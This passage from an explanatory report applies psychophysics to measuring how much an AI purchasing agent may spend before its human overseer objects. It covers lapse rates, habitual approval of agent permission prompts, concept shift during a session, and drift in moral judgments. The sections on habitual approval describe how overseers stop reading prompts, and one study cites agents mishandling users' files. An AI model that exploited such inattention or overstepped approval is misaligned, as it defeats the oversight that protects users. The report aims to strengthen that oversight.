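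Wichmann and Hill then simulated forced-choice experiments with 120 to 960 trials, seven ways of spacing the questions, and true lapse rates from 0 to 5%. Assuming a lapse rate of zero shifted the estimated threshold by up to 8% of the stimulus range and made the estimated slope up to 30% too shallow. More trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing the bias, so with 960 trials the true value was often outside the 95% interval.

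A slope that is 30% too shallow makes the spread 43% too large, which would lower the purchasing agent's cautious limit from $23 to $15. This error is at least on the safe side, unlike the underestimated spreads that Paire and colleagues found with 64 questions.

Wichmann and Hill recommended fitting the lapse rate along with the threshold and slope, but restricting it to between 0 and 6%. Fixing it at a small value such as 2% also worked if the true rate was within about one percentage point of that value. They considered that margin too narrow, since the fitted rate for even a single observer varied from 0 to 5% across experiments. The fitted rate was a poor estimate of the true one, but they accepted this because they included it only to keep lapses from biasing the threshold and slope estimates.

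They described the resulting estimates as essentially unbiased. In *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*, Prins reports failing to replicate this in 2012. Both the threshold and the slope showed systematic bias, especially when an adaptive method had chosen the questions. Freeing the lapse rate afterwards didn't remove the bias and sometimes made it worse. According to the Palamedes Toolbox documentation, this is because the lapse rate shows only where the curve has almost leveled off, and the original psi method asks very few questions there.

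The procedures that need the fewest judgments also collect the least evidence about lapses. A procedure could measure the lapse rate as well, but Prins found that this wastes many trials. If an overseer gets 2% of the questions at the extremes wrong, even 20 of those questions would probably not reveal a single error. Psi-marginal is a compromise that asks an extreme question only when the answer would help estimate the boundary or spread.

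### Inattentive listeners and children

Careless answers affect some procedures far more than others. *How Does Inattention Influence the Robustness and Efficiency of Adaptive Procedures* (Xu, Hülsmeier and colleagues, 2024) examined which hearing tests would still work if taken on a smartphone without supervision. It simulated seven procedures 1,000 times each, with 50 trials per run and a true threshold of 15 decibels. Inattentive listeners either had a constant tendency to miss even loud tones or answered at random on 10% or 20% of trials. Both kinds gave broadly similar results. The table shows results for listeners who sometimes answered at random, with no other false alarms.

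| Procedure | Typical error, fully attentive (dB) | 10% random answers | 20% random answers | Last column on the purchasing scale, in doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRaBr (two tones, adjustable gap) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| QUEST+ | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Updated maximum likelihood | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Automated clinical test | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SIUD (two tones, fixed gap) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
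| Maximum likelihood | 1.3 | 4.3 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| SIAM (half the trials silent) | 4.0 | 9.5 | 20.7 | 5.2 |

The simulated listeners had a spread of 2 decibels, so 4 decibels correspond to one doubling for the purchasing agent's overseer. With 20% random answers, QUEST+ estimates would still typically fall between $53 and $77, while the older maximum likelihood procedure would be off by a factor of more than three. Xu and colleagues found that inattention harmed the older procedure less when it came after the fifth trial, which is expected if early answers influence which questions come later.

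Xu and colleagues helped QUEST+ by giving it the listener's true spread, which prevented lapses from being fitted as a flatter curve, and by using the median of the levels it presented as its estimate. The first step wouldn't be possible with an overseer, whose true spread would be unknown.

The most robust procedure, GRaBr, plays two tones of different loudness, and the listener reports how many they heard. It then narrows the loudness gap around the threshold. Someone could adapt this for overseers by showing them two prices for the same item and asking how many are acceptable, though nobody appears to have tried it.

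Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, tested 70 children aged six to nine, who were likely to lose concentration, and 19 adults. The participants judged which of two patterns of moving dots was faster, under three procedures (QUEST, a staircase and a fixed list). Each procedure included 16 very easy catch trials to detect lapses. About half of the participants made no errors on these, and the youngest children made the most. Among the 70 participants with usable thresholds, those who had missed at least one catch trial had an average threshold of 1.37 degrees per second, compared with 0.97 for the rest.

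Some of that gap may reflect poorer motion perception, so the researchers also simulated an observer with a fixed threshold, 2,000 times at each lapse rate. Taking QUEST's most probable value as the estimate gave the worst bias. Fitting a new curve to the same trials did much better. When the observer guessed on 40% of trials, the two estimates differed by 2.57 degrees per second, more than twice the true threshold of 0.97. The new fit helped even with the lapse rate fixed at zero, and it needs no extra judgments, so there is little reason not to do it.

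Both of Manning and colleagues' findings come from forced-choice tasks, where a random answer can only make someone look less sensitive. When an overseer answers accept-or-reject questions at random, the errors go in both directions and roughly cancel at the 50% point. Lapses balanced between accepting and rejecting should therefore affect the estimate of the overseer's spread more than the estimate of the boundary, unless the lapses come early.

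### When approval becomes a habit

Many people who supervise AI agents make a different kind of error by clicking "approve" without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they do object when they engage with a question.

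Anthropic also tested this directly. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were in a coding study, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session is hard to explain if people were reading each prompt.

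People seem to do better in short sessions with plain descriptions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 34 people approved or denied 18 actions one at a time, spending about eight seconds on each. They approved 94% of the actions their task required but only 40% of those that went beyond it. Two of the actions that went beyond it were a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of participants approved, and a public post saying the user was traveling, which 21% approved. Approval rates that differ this much must depend on the content of the actions.

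Habitual approval affects the estimate differently from random answers because it is one-sided. If the overseer approves a share h of purchases unread, the probability of a rejection becomes (1 − h)F, and the point where it reaches 50% moves up:

| Purchases approved unread | Where rejections reach 50% |
| --- | --- |
| None | $64 |
| 10% | $69 |
| 30% | $88 |
| 40% | $112 |
| 50% or more | Nowhere |

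In the last case, a staircase would climb to the top of the scale and stay there, making the overseer look extremely permissive. The planted commands suggest that roughly 86% of approvals were given without reading. At that rate, the measurement would take about twelve times as many judgments as with an attentive overseer, even if the rate were known exactly.

Habit can also grow gradually. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while comments on the code fell by 22%. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found that approval of AI code rose steadily, with no sudden jumps. If the overseer's odds of approving purchases rose by as much, the $64 boundary would appear to move to $80.

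Whether such a rise is an error depends on its cause. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code improved or that reviewers learned it was reliable. They lean towards habit as the explanation because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less, and because approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, similarly warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, and doesn't necessarily show growing trust.

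Some approvals don't reflect a judgment of severity. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and traced 105 partly to user review. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files, so the user had no good way to judge it. For all these reasons, a log of past approvals is a poor source for estimating an overseer's boundary, and a short session of questions that the overseer has agreed to answer is much better.

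### Catching careless answers

Catch questions have obvious answers and don't influence which question comes next. They made up a fifth of the questions in the adaptive sessions of Manning and colleagues' study and in two of the procedures that Xu and colleagues simulated. In a 75-question session, the 15 easy questions that keep the overseer from tiring could also serve as catch questions.

Fifteen catch questions are enough to expose serious carelessness but not mild carelessness. An overseer who answers one question in ten at random has a 46% chance of getting all 15 right. Habitual approval is easier to detect if the catch questions ask about $1,024 purchases, since someone who approves everything will pass every $1 question. If the overseer approves half of all purchases unread, five $1,024 questions have a 97% chance of catching at least one unread approval.

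A wrong answer to a catch question may also be sincere. The simplest check is to ask again about a different item at the same price. With a 2% rate of stray rejections, two in a row at $1 would happen by accident only once in 2,500 times, so a second rejection almost certainly means that the overseer's limit is below the scale. The check takes one extra judgment, and only when an answer looks wrong, so it is probably the most efficient of the remedies.

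If the lapse rate is a free parameter, the catch questions also help estimate it, provided that the final fit includes them. But fifteen answers are too few to estimate it well, because if the true rate is 5%, the standard error is more than five percentage points. For a session of this length, it seems reasonable to fix the rate at 2% for each end and then repeat the fit with 1% and 5%. If the cautious limit changes a lot, it depends on a handful of odd answers, and more questions near that limit would help.

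Response times can reveal careless answers without extra questions. An overseer who takes one second to judge a three-sentence description hasn't read it. The study with 18 actions dropped 8 of its 121 submissions based on a combination of completion time and survey responses. But a screen should drop only answers too fast to have involved reading, because people are naturally quick when a purchase is far from their boundary. Discarding one judgment in ten means collecting 11% more to make up the loss. A long delay doesn't prove care. Yu and colleagues' reviewers took 13.5 hours to respond in their later reviews, up from 3.9 in their earlier ones, probably because the requests sat in a queue, and they wrote fewer comments.

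These checks don't make a tired person attentive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, dividing long oversight work into shifts, and monitoring whether someone disagrees with the agent less over time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who worked with AI said they adjusted their effort to the stakes, the time available and their interest in the task. An overseer who knows that the answers will set a real spending limit has a reason to read the questions. Splitting 75 questions over two sittings would also keep each sitting below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught almost nothing.

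## Does asking the questions move the boundary?

An overseer who reads every question carefully may still become stricter or more lenient during a session. Psychologists call a change in the response curve during measurement nonstationarity. Tiredness and practice can cause it, but so can the questions themselves, because people judge each case partly against those they have just seen. Adaptive procedures may be especially prone to this because they show the overseer far more borderline cases than a purchasing agent normally would.

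### When bad cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, report seven studies with 342 Harvard students. In the first, 21 students classified 1,000 dots, shown one at a time, as blue or not blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, that share began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6%. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

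The other six studies varied this design:

| Study | People | Judgments each | What was new | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 39 | 1,000 dots | A warning that blue dots would become rarer | Same shift |
| 3 | 91 | 800 dots | Instructions to be consistent, with or without a bonus | Shift in every group, smallest with the bonus |
| 4 | 37 | 800 dots | A sudden fall in blue dots for some people | Same shift as with a gradual fall |
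| 5 | 22 | 1,000 dots | Blue dots became more common, from 6% to 50% | Opposite shift: fewer dots called blue |
| 6 | 48 | 800 faces | Threatening faces became rare | More faces called threatening |
| 7 | 84 | 240 research proposals | Unethical proposals became rare | More ambiguous proposals rejected |

Study 3 suggests that an overseer can't prevent the shift just by trying to be consistent. The statistical term measuring the shift was 22.0 without special instructions, 27.8 when people were told to give the same answer to a repeated dot, and 15.3 when they also had a chance of a bonus. The bonus was only $10 for the five most consistent participants, so a stronger incentive might work better.

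Study 7 is the closest to AI oversight because participants acted as members of an ethics board, approving or rejecting proposals that online raters had already scored. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. For one group, a third of the proposals were unethical throughout. For a second group, the share fell from a third in the first 96 proposals to about 4% in the last 72. The second group rejected more ambiguous proposals among its last 48 than among its first 48, while the first group did not. Levari and colleagues point out that such questions have no objectively correct answers, so the shift was in the boundary itself, which a session about spending limits is meant to measure.

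### Where the effect is weak or reversed

Mühlbauer's *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the color result in two experiments. Results for more complex concepts are less consistent. *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) copied the design of Study 7 with 138 German students, who judged whether each of 240 statements described a mental illness. The statements ranged from smacking while eating to being unable to tell what is real. As clear cases became rare, the students became more likely to judge that a statement described an illness, but the effect was small (an odds ratio of 1.66, p = 0.02), and the researchers estimated the study's power to detect it at only 65%. If the odds of rejection by the purchasing agent's overseer rose by the same ratio, the $64 boundary would fall to about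 $54.

Devine and colleagues reported in 2022 that women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call other bodies overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated the study with 201 women and found a much smaller shift in the same direction, which could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.26). It attributes the weaker result to the design, which it had copied from the original. The bodies that people found ambiguous belonged to the category that became rare, so participants saw few of them late in the session, when the shift should have been largest.

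In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor doubt that the effect is universal. They cite studies that found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's, and suggest that it may depend on what people have already learned about a subject. They trained a small neural network on sequences in which one category became rare. The network shifted the other way and missed 39% of the rare cases, because favoring the common category reduces errors. A similar model trained to stand in for the overseer might not reproduce a shift like the one in Study 7.

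People also shift the other way when they search for rare targets, such as weapons in luggage: they need more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large average effect of 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies with extreme results may have inflated it. The effect was larger when people learned after each answer whether they were right.

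Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, ran the same letter search with and without feedback. When targets were rare, the 106 people given feedback missed more of them, while the 98 given none showed no reliable change in misses but reported more targets that weren't there.

Feedback also mattered in a much larger dataset. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analyzed answers from 803 people who judged whether skin images showed cancer. With feedback, people were less willing to call an image cancer when cancer made up 20% of the images than when it made up 50%. Without feedback, they were very slightly more willing at 20%, but the difference was not significant. A difference that small would move the $64 boundary on the purchasing scale by about a dollar.

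Accept-or-reject questions about spending have no answer key, so a measurement session resembles the conditions without feedback. Wolfe also found that a block of 80 images with feedback changed how people judged the next block, even a day or more later, while a block without feedback had no reliable effect. This is weak evidence that a session would not have a lasting effect on the overseer's judgments. The effect of feedback is also a good reason not to comment on the answers during the session, for example by telling the overseer that most people would have accepted a purchase.

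### Range and frequency

A leading explanation for the shift is Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory. It holds that people judge a case by its position between the mildest and most severe cases they have seen, and by its rank among them. A simple version is

J(x) = w · R(x) + (1 − w) · Q(x)

Here R is how far x lies along the range, from 0 to 1, Q is the share of cases milder than x, and w is the weight on the range. Suppose the overseer rejects a purchase whenever J is above 0.6 and gives both parts equal weight. The boundary then depends on which purchases the overseer has been seeing, even though all three mixes below belong to the same $1 to $1,024 range:

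| Mix of purchases | R at the boundary | Q at the boundary | Boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread evenly over the scale | 0.6 | 0.6 | $64 |
| Everyday mix, with 80% below $16 | 0.4 | 0.8 | $16 |
| Staircase, with half below the boundary | 0.7 | 0.5 | $128 |

In the everyday mix, a $64 purchase costs more than almost everything else, so it seems more severe than it does in the evenly spread list. In the staircase, many questions involve similarly priced purchases, so a $64 purchase seems ordinary.

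The eightfold gap between the last two rows comes from invented numbers, since nobody has measured the weights for judgments about spending. The gap is probably exaggerated, because a real overseer knows from shopping what things cost.

The theory has some direct support. Albrecht and Spektor describe a 2022 experiment in which Levari made one category rarer but also widened its range, so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. This reduced or eliminated the shift. But Mühlbauer found that a rival account, criterion-setting theory, could also predict the size and timing of the color shift. In that theory, each case and answer slightly adjusts the criterion for the next.

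### What this could mean for adaptive procedures

No study appears to have tested whether an adaptive procedure causes this kind of shift in overseers, so the following is an inference. A staircase, QUEST and the psi method all concentrate their questions near the boundary, where the overseer rejects about half of the purchases. In daily use, most purchases are plainly fine. An overseer who starts a session therefore goes from seeing few bad cases to seeing many, like the participants in Study 5, who became less willing to call dots blue. The overseer would become more lenient during the session, and the measured limit would be too high for everyday use.

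Two things could weaken or reverse this effect. First, the session may be too short, since participants in Study 7 made about 100 judgments after the mix began to change and before the final comparison. Second, in everyday oversight the overseer sees how purchases turn out, and if nearly all turn out well, that feedback could make them slower to object, as in the search experiments. A habit of approving without reading would have the same effect. The everyday boundary could then be higher than the measured one.

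It is also debatable whether the right boundary is the overseer's everyday one or the one from the session. Levari and colleagues note that a shopper should accept speckled bananas as ripe when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer should not start treating jaywalking as assault when violent crime falls. A spending limit could reasonably shift or stay fixed. The everyday boundary seems the better default because it determines which purchases the overseer will object to. But if, on reflection, the overseer prefers the stricter or looser standard from the session, that preference should count for more.

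### When answers are not independent

Even when the boundary moves up and down with no overall trend, the movement makes an estimate look more precise than it is, because the earlier formulas assume that answers are independent. Jones, Curran and colleagues found in *Sequential Effects in Response Time Reveal Learning Mechanisms and Event Representations* that responses in two-choice tasks depend on the sequence of stimuli going back at least five trials. Jones, Love and Maddox distinguish effects on the decision from effects on perception. For example, an overseer might repeat "reject" because it was their last answer, or see an $80 purchase as cheap because the last one cost $300.

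Suppose the answers come in blocks of n, and any two answers in a block have a correlation of r after allowing for their prices. If a single answer has variance v, the variance of the number of rejections in a block is

n · v + n(n − 1) · r · v = n · v · [1 + (n − 1)r]

The correlation multiplies the variance by the factor in brackets. Overdispersion is the statistical term for this extra variation in the answers, beyond what a fixed response curve would produce. With blocks of 20 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so 60 judgments in three blocks provide only as much information as 31 independent ones. The ideal 95% range for the $64 boundary widens from $54–$76 to $50–$82, and a 95% interval calculated without the correction would contain the true boundary only about 84% of the time.

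A modest movement of the boundary is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. For questions near the boundary, r is roughly τ²/(4s²), where τ is the standard deviation of the boundary from block to block and s is the spread. If the spread is half a doubling, a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a boundary that typically moves between about $55 and $75.

The benefit of extra questions depends on how long the correlation between answers lasts. If each answer had a correlation of 0.05 with the five before it and with no others, asking 50% more questions would make up for the correlation, however long the session. If the correlation extended over the whole session, 60 answers would give only as much information as about 15 independent ones, and no number of answers could give more than 20 would (1/0.05). Several short blocks with breaks are therefore better than a single long one, provided that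 the boundary really does vary between blocks.

Fründ, Haenel and Wichmann found in simulations that learning, fatigue and similar changes can make confidence intervals too narrow, and that collecting more trials doesn't fix this (*Inference for psychometric functions in the presence of nonstationary behavior*, 2011). They proposed a simple adjustment that widens the intervals.

Schütt, Harmeling and colleagues (2016) built the extra variation into the model in *Painfree and accurate Bayesian estimation of psychometric functions for (potentially) overdispersed data*. They let the probability of each answer vary around the response curve from block to block, instead of fixing it on the curve. In their tests, this gave accurate intervals even when the overdispersion was substantial.

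Both corrections estimate the extra variation from the data, and a short session gives a poor estimate. Suppose an overseer judges 20 purchases at $64 in each of four blocks and rejects 6, 9, 11 and 14 of them. The variance of these counts is 11.3, more than twice the 5 expected from a fixed boundary. But a fixed boundary would produce differences at least this large about 8% of the time, so even after 80 judgments it would be unclear whether the boundary had moved. For a session of ordinary length, it is probably safer to assume a correlation such as 0.05 and report the wider interval.

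*Random-effects psychophysics for studying individual differences in perception and cognition* (Rouder and Mehrvarz, 2026) uses a related model for differences between people. The model assumes that individual thresholds come from a common distribution and pulls each estimate towards the group average. In an invented example with ten response times per person, this reduced the average error from 71 to 60 milliseconds. The same approach could treat each block's boundary as a variation on the overseer's usual one. With only three or four blocks, though, the result would depend heavily on how much the blocks were assumed to differ.

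### Remedies and their costs

#### Interleaved staircases

Two interleaved staircases, one from each end of the scale, can reveal whether the starting point biases the estimate. If they start at $1 and $1,024 and each step doubles or halves the amount, they take about ten questions in total to reach the boundary. The test is not sensitive, because even with 30 ideally placed answers per staircase, the two estimates would have to differ by about half a doubling before chance became an unlikely explanation.

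Interleaving also can't reveal a shift that affects both staircases equally. Once both reach the boundary, about half of the purchases the overseer sees fall on each side of it, so the unnatural mix is still a problem.

#### Filler cases

Filler cases are ordinary purchases that make the session more like daily use. If the overseer normally rejects 6% of purchases, the session can match that rate only if about 12% of the questions are near the boundary, where half get rejected. Sixty informative judgments would then require 500 questions, which would take 50 minutes at six seconds each or almost three hours at 20 seconds. A session that long would encourage the habitual approval that Anthropic found after 50 prompts.

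Three fillers for every informative question would be more practical. The overseer would answer 240 questions and reject about one in eight. The fillers could also serve as catch questions, but rejections would still be about twice as common as in daily use.

#### Anchor cases

An anchor case is a question asked again at intervals to check whether the answer has changed. Anchors near the boundary also help locate it, so they add few extra judgments. Each repeat should use a different item at the same price.

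Anchors can detect only large shifts. With ten $64 purchases in each half of a session, even a twofold shift would produce a statistically clear difference only a little more than half the time. Anchors also can't show whether the boundary had already moved before the first one.

#### Drifting boundaries and old answers

The model can also let the boundary move slightly after each question. This avoids treating old and new answers as evidence about the same fixed boundary, but it makes the estimate less precise. If the boundary typically drifts by half a doubling over 60 questions, the final estimate is only as precise as one from about 16 answers with a fixed boundary, and the ideal 95% range is $46–$90. The model also needs an assumption about how fast the boundary drifts, and a single session provides little evidence for one.

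Giving less weight to old answers is simpler. If each answer counts 5% less with every new question, even a very long series is only as informative as about 39 equally weighted answers, which gives an ideal range of $51–$80. A staircase with fixed steps has a similar advantage.

Both methods estimate the boundary at the end of the session. If the questions have moved it, that is the wrong time to measure, because the overseer has had the most exposure to the unnatural mix by then. A drift model can estimate the boundary at the first question, when the overseer's standard should still reflect everyday purchases. But this estimate would be imprecise because early questions are often far from the boundary.

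#### Identifying who is likely to shift

Asking how confident the overseer is may also help. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger had 81 people sort two kinds of fictional characters, one of which became rare for some participants. People who were more confident before the change made fewer false alarms after it. This is only an association, so raising an overseer's confidence might not make their boundary any steadier. Still, low confidence early on would be a reason to plan more checks.

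#### Testing the limit in daily use

The most direct check is to try the measured limit in daily use. After the session, the agent could ask about ten purchases near $64 over the following days, scattered among its ordinary requests. If the boundary is still $64, the overseer should reject about half of them, with only a 5% chance of rejecting eight or more. If the everyday boundary is $32, that chance rises to 89%. Eight or more rejections would therefore indicate that the session's limit was too high, and the check requires only ten extra judgments.

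## Would the overseer draw the same line next week?

An overseer who sets a spending limit on Monday may judge the same purchases differently a week later. When researchers asked people the same moral questions on several days, people nearly always repeated their answers to easy questions but were less consistent on hard ones. Random variation in judgments around a fixed boundary could account for most of those changes. But if the boundary itself moves from day to day, even modestly, asking more questions on the same day can't average out the movement.

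### The same questions on different days

The studies with the most repetition concern kidney transplants. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in details such as the years of life they stood to gain and the time they had already waited. Participants made 60 choices per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six cases, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize the cases.

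In the cases the researchers designed to be easy, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. In the second of two studies, with 52 people in the analysis, this fell to between 86% and 88% in the three hard cases. According to the paper's summary, 10% to 18% of answers on controversial cases changed. Only five of the 52 people answered all six cases the same way every time.

Careless clicking probably explains little of this. The second study asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one hard case. Wolff and colleagues' participants likewise slowed down near their own boundaries.

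Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study of the same kind. They analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, held about two days apart. The same six cases appeared twice in each session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate six dilemmas in which someone can sacrifice one person to save five. Participants used a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. Half of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person had switched sides. The share who switched ranged from 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas, and 46% of participants did not switch sides on any of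 them.

### Changed answers don't prove that the boundary moved

Suppose the purchasing agent's overseer has an 85% chance of rejecting a $117 purchase, as in the running example. They would depart from their usual answer 15% of the time, and any two of their answers would differ 26% of the time (2 × 0.85 × 0.15), even though their boundary never moves. A fixed response curve would therefore produce changed answers at the rates in these studies for cases near the boundary.

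The calculation also shows why the studies' percentages aren't directly comparable. The kidney studies count how often a person departs from their usual answer, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong count how often two of a person's answers differ, which happens more often. The kidney measure understates randomness when a case appears only a few times. Someone who answered by coin flip all six times they saw a case would still match their own majority answer 66% of the time on average.

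Other results from the kidney studies fit a fixed curve too. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each fact about the patients, then used those weights to calculate how close each choice was for that person. Answers were less stable when the choice was closer, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for the hard cases.

They also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. A person's models from two sessions agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. Models fitted to answers generated by a rule with no randomness agreed on about 88%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but a person with a fixed boundary and some randomness would also fall short of 88%, because random answers make every fitted model less accurate. A fairer baseline would add the same randomness to the rule.

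Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round and analyzed the answers of 241 people. Those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. This would fit with some people being close to undecided on a dilemma and repeatedly landing on different sides of it. If the first changes had been lasting changes of view, people should mostly have kept their new answers.

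#### Better evidence of drift

With a fixed curve, models fitted to two sessions should agree equally well whether the sessions are two days apart or eight. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew, with a correlation of only −0.12.

A fixed curve also can't explain a change in how people decide. About half of the participants gave fairly stable answers to the repeated cases, and as the sessions went on, they based their choices on fewer facts about the patients, either because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were getting tired.

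The third piece of evidence is weaker. For the 153 least stable people, a model trained on one session made more mistakes as more questions passed after training. The rise was statistically clear for three of the four training sessions. One of those three was the fourth session, which left only the fifth to predict. That rise therefore happened within a single sitting and could reflect tiredness. If people answered more randomly in later sessions, their answers would also be harder to predict, even if the boundary had not moved.

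The same group also showed a steep rise in what the researchers call model shift, but this is weak evidence of drift. Model shift adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only go up, even if every change is estimation error.

There is good evidence of some drift over a week or so, but not of much. However, the kidney studies could have missed an important kind of drift, because their participants chose between two patients, and such comparisons can't show whether someone has become stricter overall. The sacrificial dilemmas are closer to accept-or-reject questions because participants decide whether to act at all.

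### What a moving boundary costs

Suppose the overseer's boundary on any given day is their usual boundary plus a random shift with a standard deviation of t doublings. If the overseer gives N ideally placed judgments, divided equally over D days, the variance of the estimated boundary is

t²/D + 4s²/N

The first term comes from the day-to-day shifts. Asking more questions on the same day doesn't reduce it, as with correlated answers within a session. The second term is the familiar error from random answers.

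Nobody has measured t for spending limits. The table assumes that it is half a doubling, the same as the spread s.

| Judgments | Days | Standard deviation of the estimate, in doublings | 95% range for the $64 boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 0.55 | $30 to $135 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.51 | $32 to $128 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.32 | $42 to $98 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.24 | $46 to $89 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.16 | $52 to $79 |

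Twenty judgments spread over five days give a better estimate than a hundred in one day. With these values, randomness in the answers and variation between days contribute equally to the error after four judgments in a day. Beyond that, asking more questions in the same sitting improves the estimate less than coming back on another day.

Each session also takes effort to start, because the overseer has to stop what they are doing and reread the instructions. If that takes as much effort as c judgments, the most efficient session has (2s/t) · √c judgments, which comes to six for c = 9. The first session would have to be longer, but later ones could start from the previous estimate.

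The last row of the table may be the most practical option. An agent already in use could ask two well-chosen questions a day for a month, which would also keep the mix of purchases close to normal.

These results depend on t, the amount the boundary moves from day to day. If t were only a tenth of a doubling, 100 judgments made in one day would leave an error of 0.14 doublings, and spreading them over five days would reduce the error only to 0.11.

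#### Measuring the movement

Counting changed answers is a poor way to estimate t. With a fixed boundary, the overseer accepts a $128 purchase 12% of the time. If the boundary moves by half a doubling from day to day, the rate rises only to about 16%. That difference would be very hard to notice, but the same movement multiplies the error after 100 judgments in one day by five.

It is much better to estimate the boundary separately each day and compare the estimates. With 20 ideal judgments a day, the daily estimates would have a standard deviation of 0.22 doublings if the boundary were fixed, and 0.55 if t were half a doubling. Five days would be enough to detect the difference about 80% of the time, if the spread is known. With n judgments a day, subtracting 4s²/n from the variance of the daily estimates gives an estimate of t².

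The uncertainty of the average of the daily estimates is their standard deviation divided by √D. This covers both sources of error, so they don't have to be separated. Five days give only a rough idea of how much the boundary moves, so the 95% range has to be wider than the one in the table, typically about $40 to $103 instead of $46 to $89.

A moving boundary also lowers the cautious limit. An agent that stopped at $23 would have 5% of its purchases at that price rejected if the boundary were fixed, but about 7% if t were half a doubling. To bring rejections back to 5% over many days, the limit would have to be $20.

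The formula assumes that the boundary fluctuates around a stable center and that one day's shift doesn't help predict the next day's. If the effect of a bad mood or a tight month lasts for several days, the sessions should be further apart. If the center itself moves, as the falling agreement in Keswani and colleagues' study suggests it might, old answers gradually become misleading and the boundary needs to be measured again from time to time. The kidney studies lasted no more than about two weeks, so they don't show how often this is needed.

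### Is there a boundary to find?

The overseer may have no boundary at all, rather than one that moves, because people also answer questions on which they have no view. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers, called non-attitudes, in 1964, after finding that the same people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related from one survey to the next. The psychologist Paul Slovic developed a related idea, that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations come to mind.

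Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that both problems affect reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their responses. In one dataset, the same person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In another, a person gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

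The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave identical content ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, and 14 as constructed preferences. All 44 cases involved inconsistent ratings, so these proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general.

Inconsistency can also change the overall result. In the harm dataset, people who were more consistent than average gave ratings about 13 points higher than the rest. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

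Removing any large group of people would flip some close majorities, so that figure is best compared with the result of removing the same number at random. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from a ceiling effect in the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering people this way would produce better AI models.

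#### Random answers can still follow a curve

Unstable answers can still reflect real preferences. Someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and that preference can be measured. The response curve relies on the same idea. If an overseer rejects steadily more often as the price rises, and at about the same rates on different days, the overseer has a boundary even though they are equally likely to accept or reject at $64.

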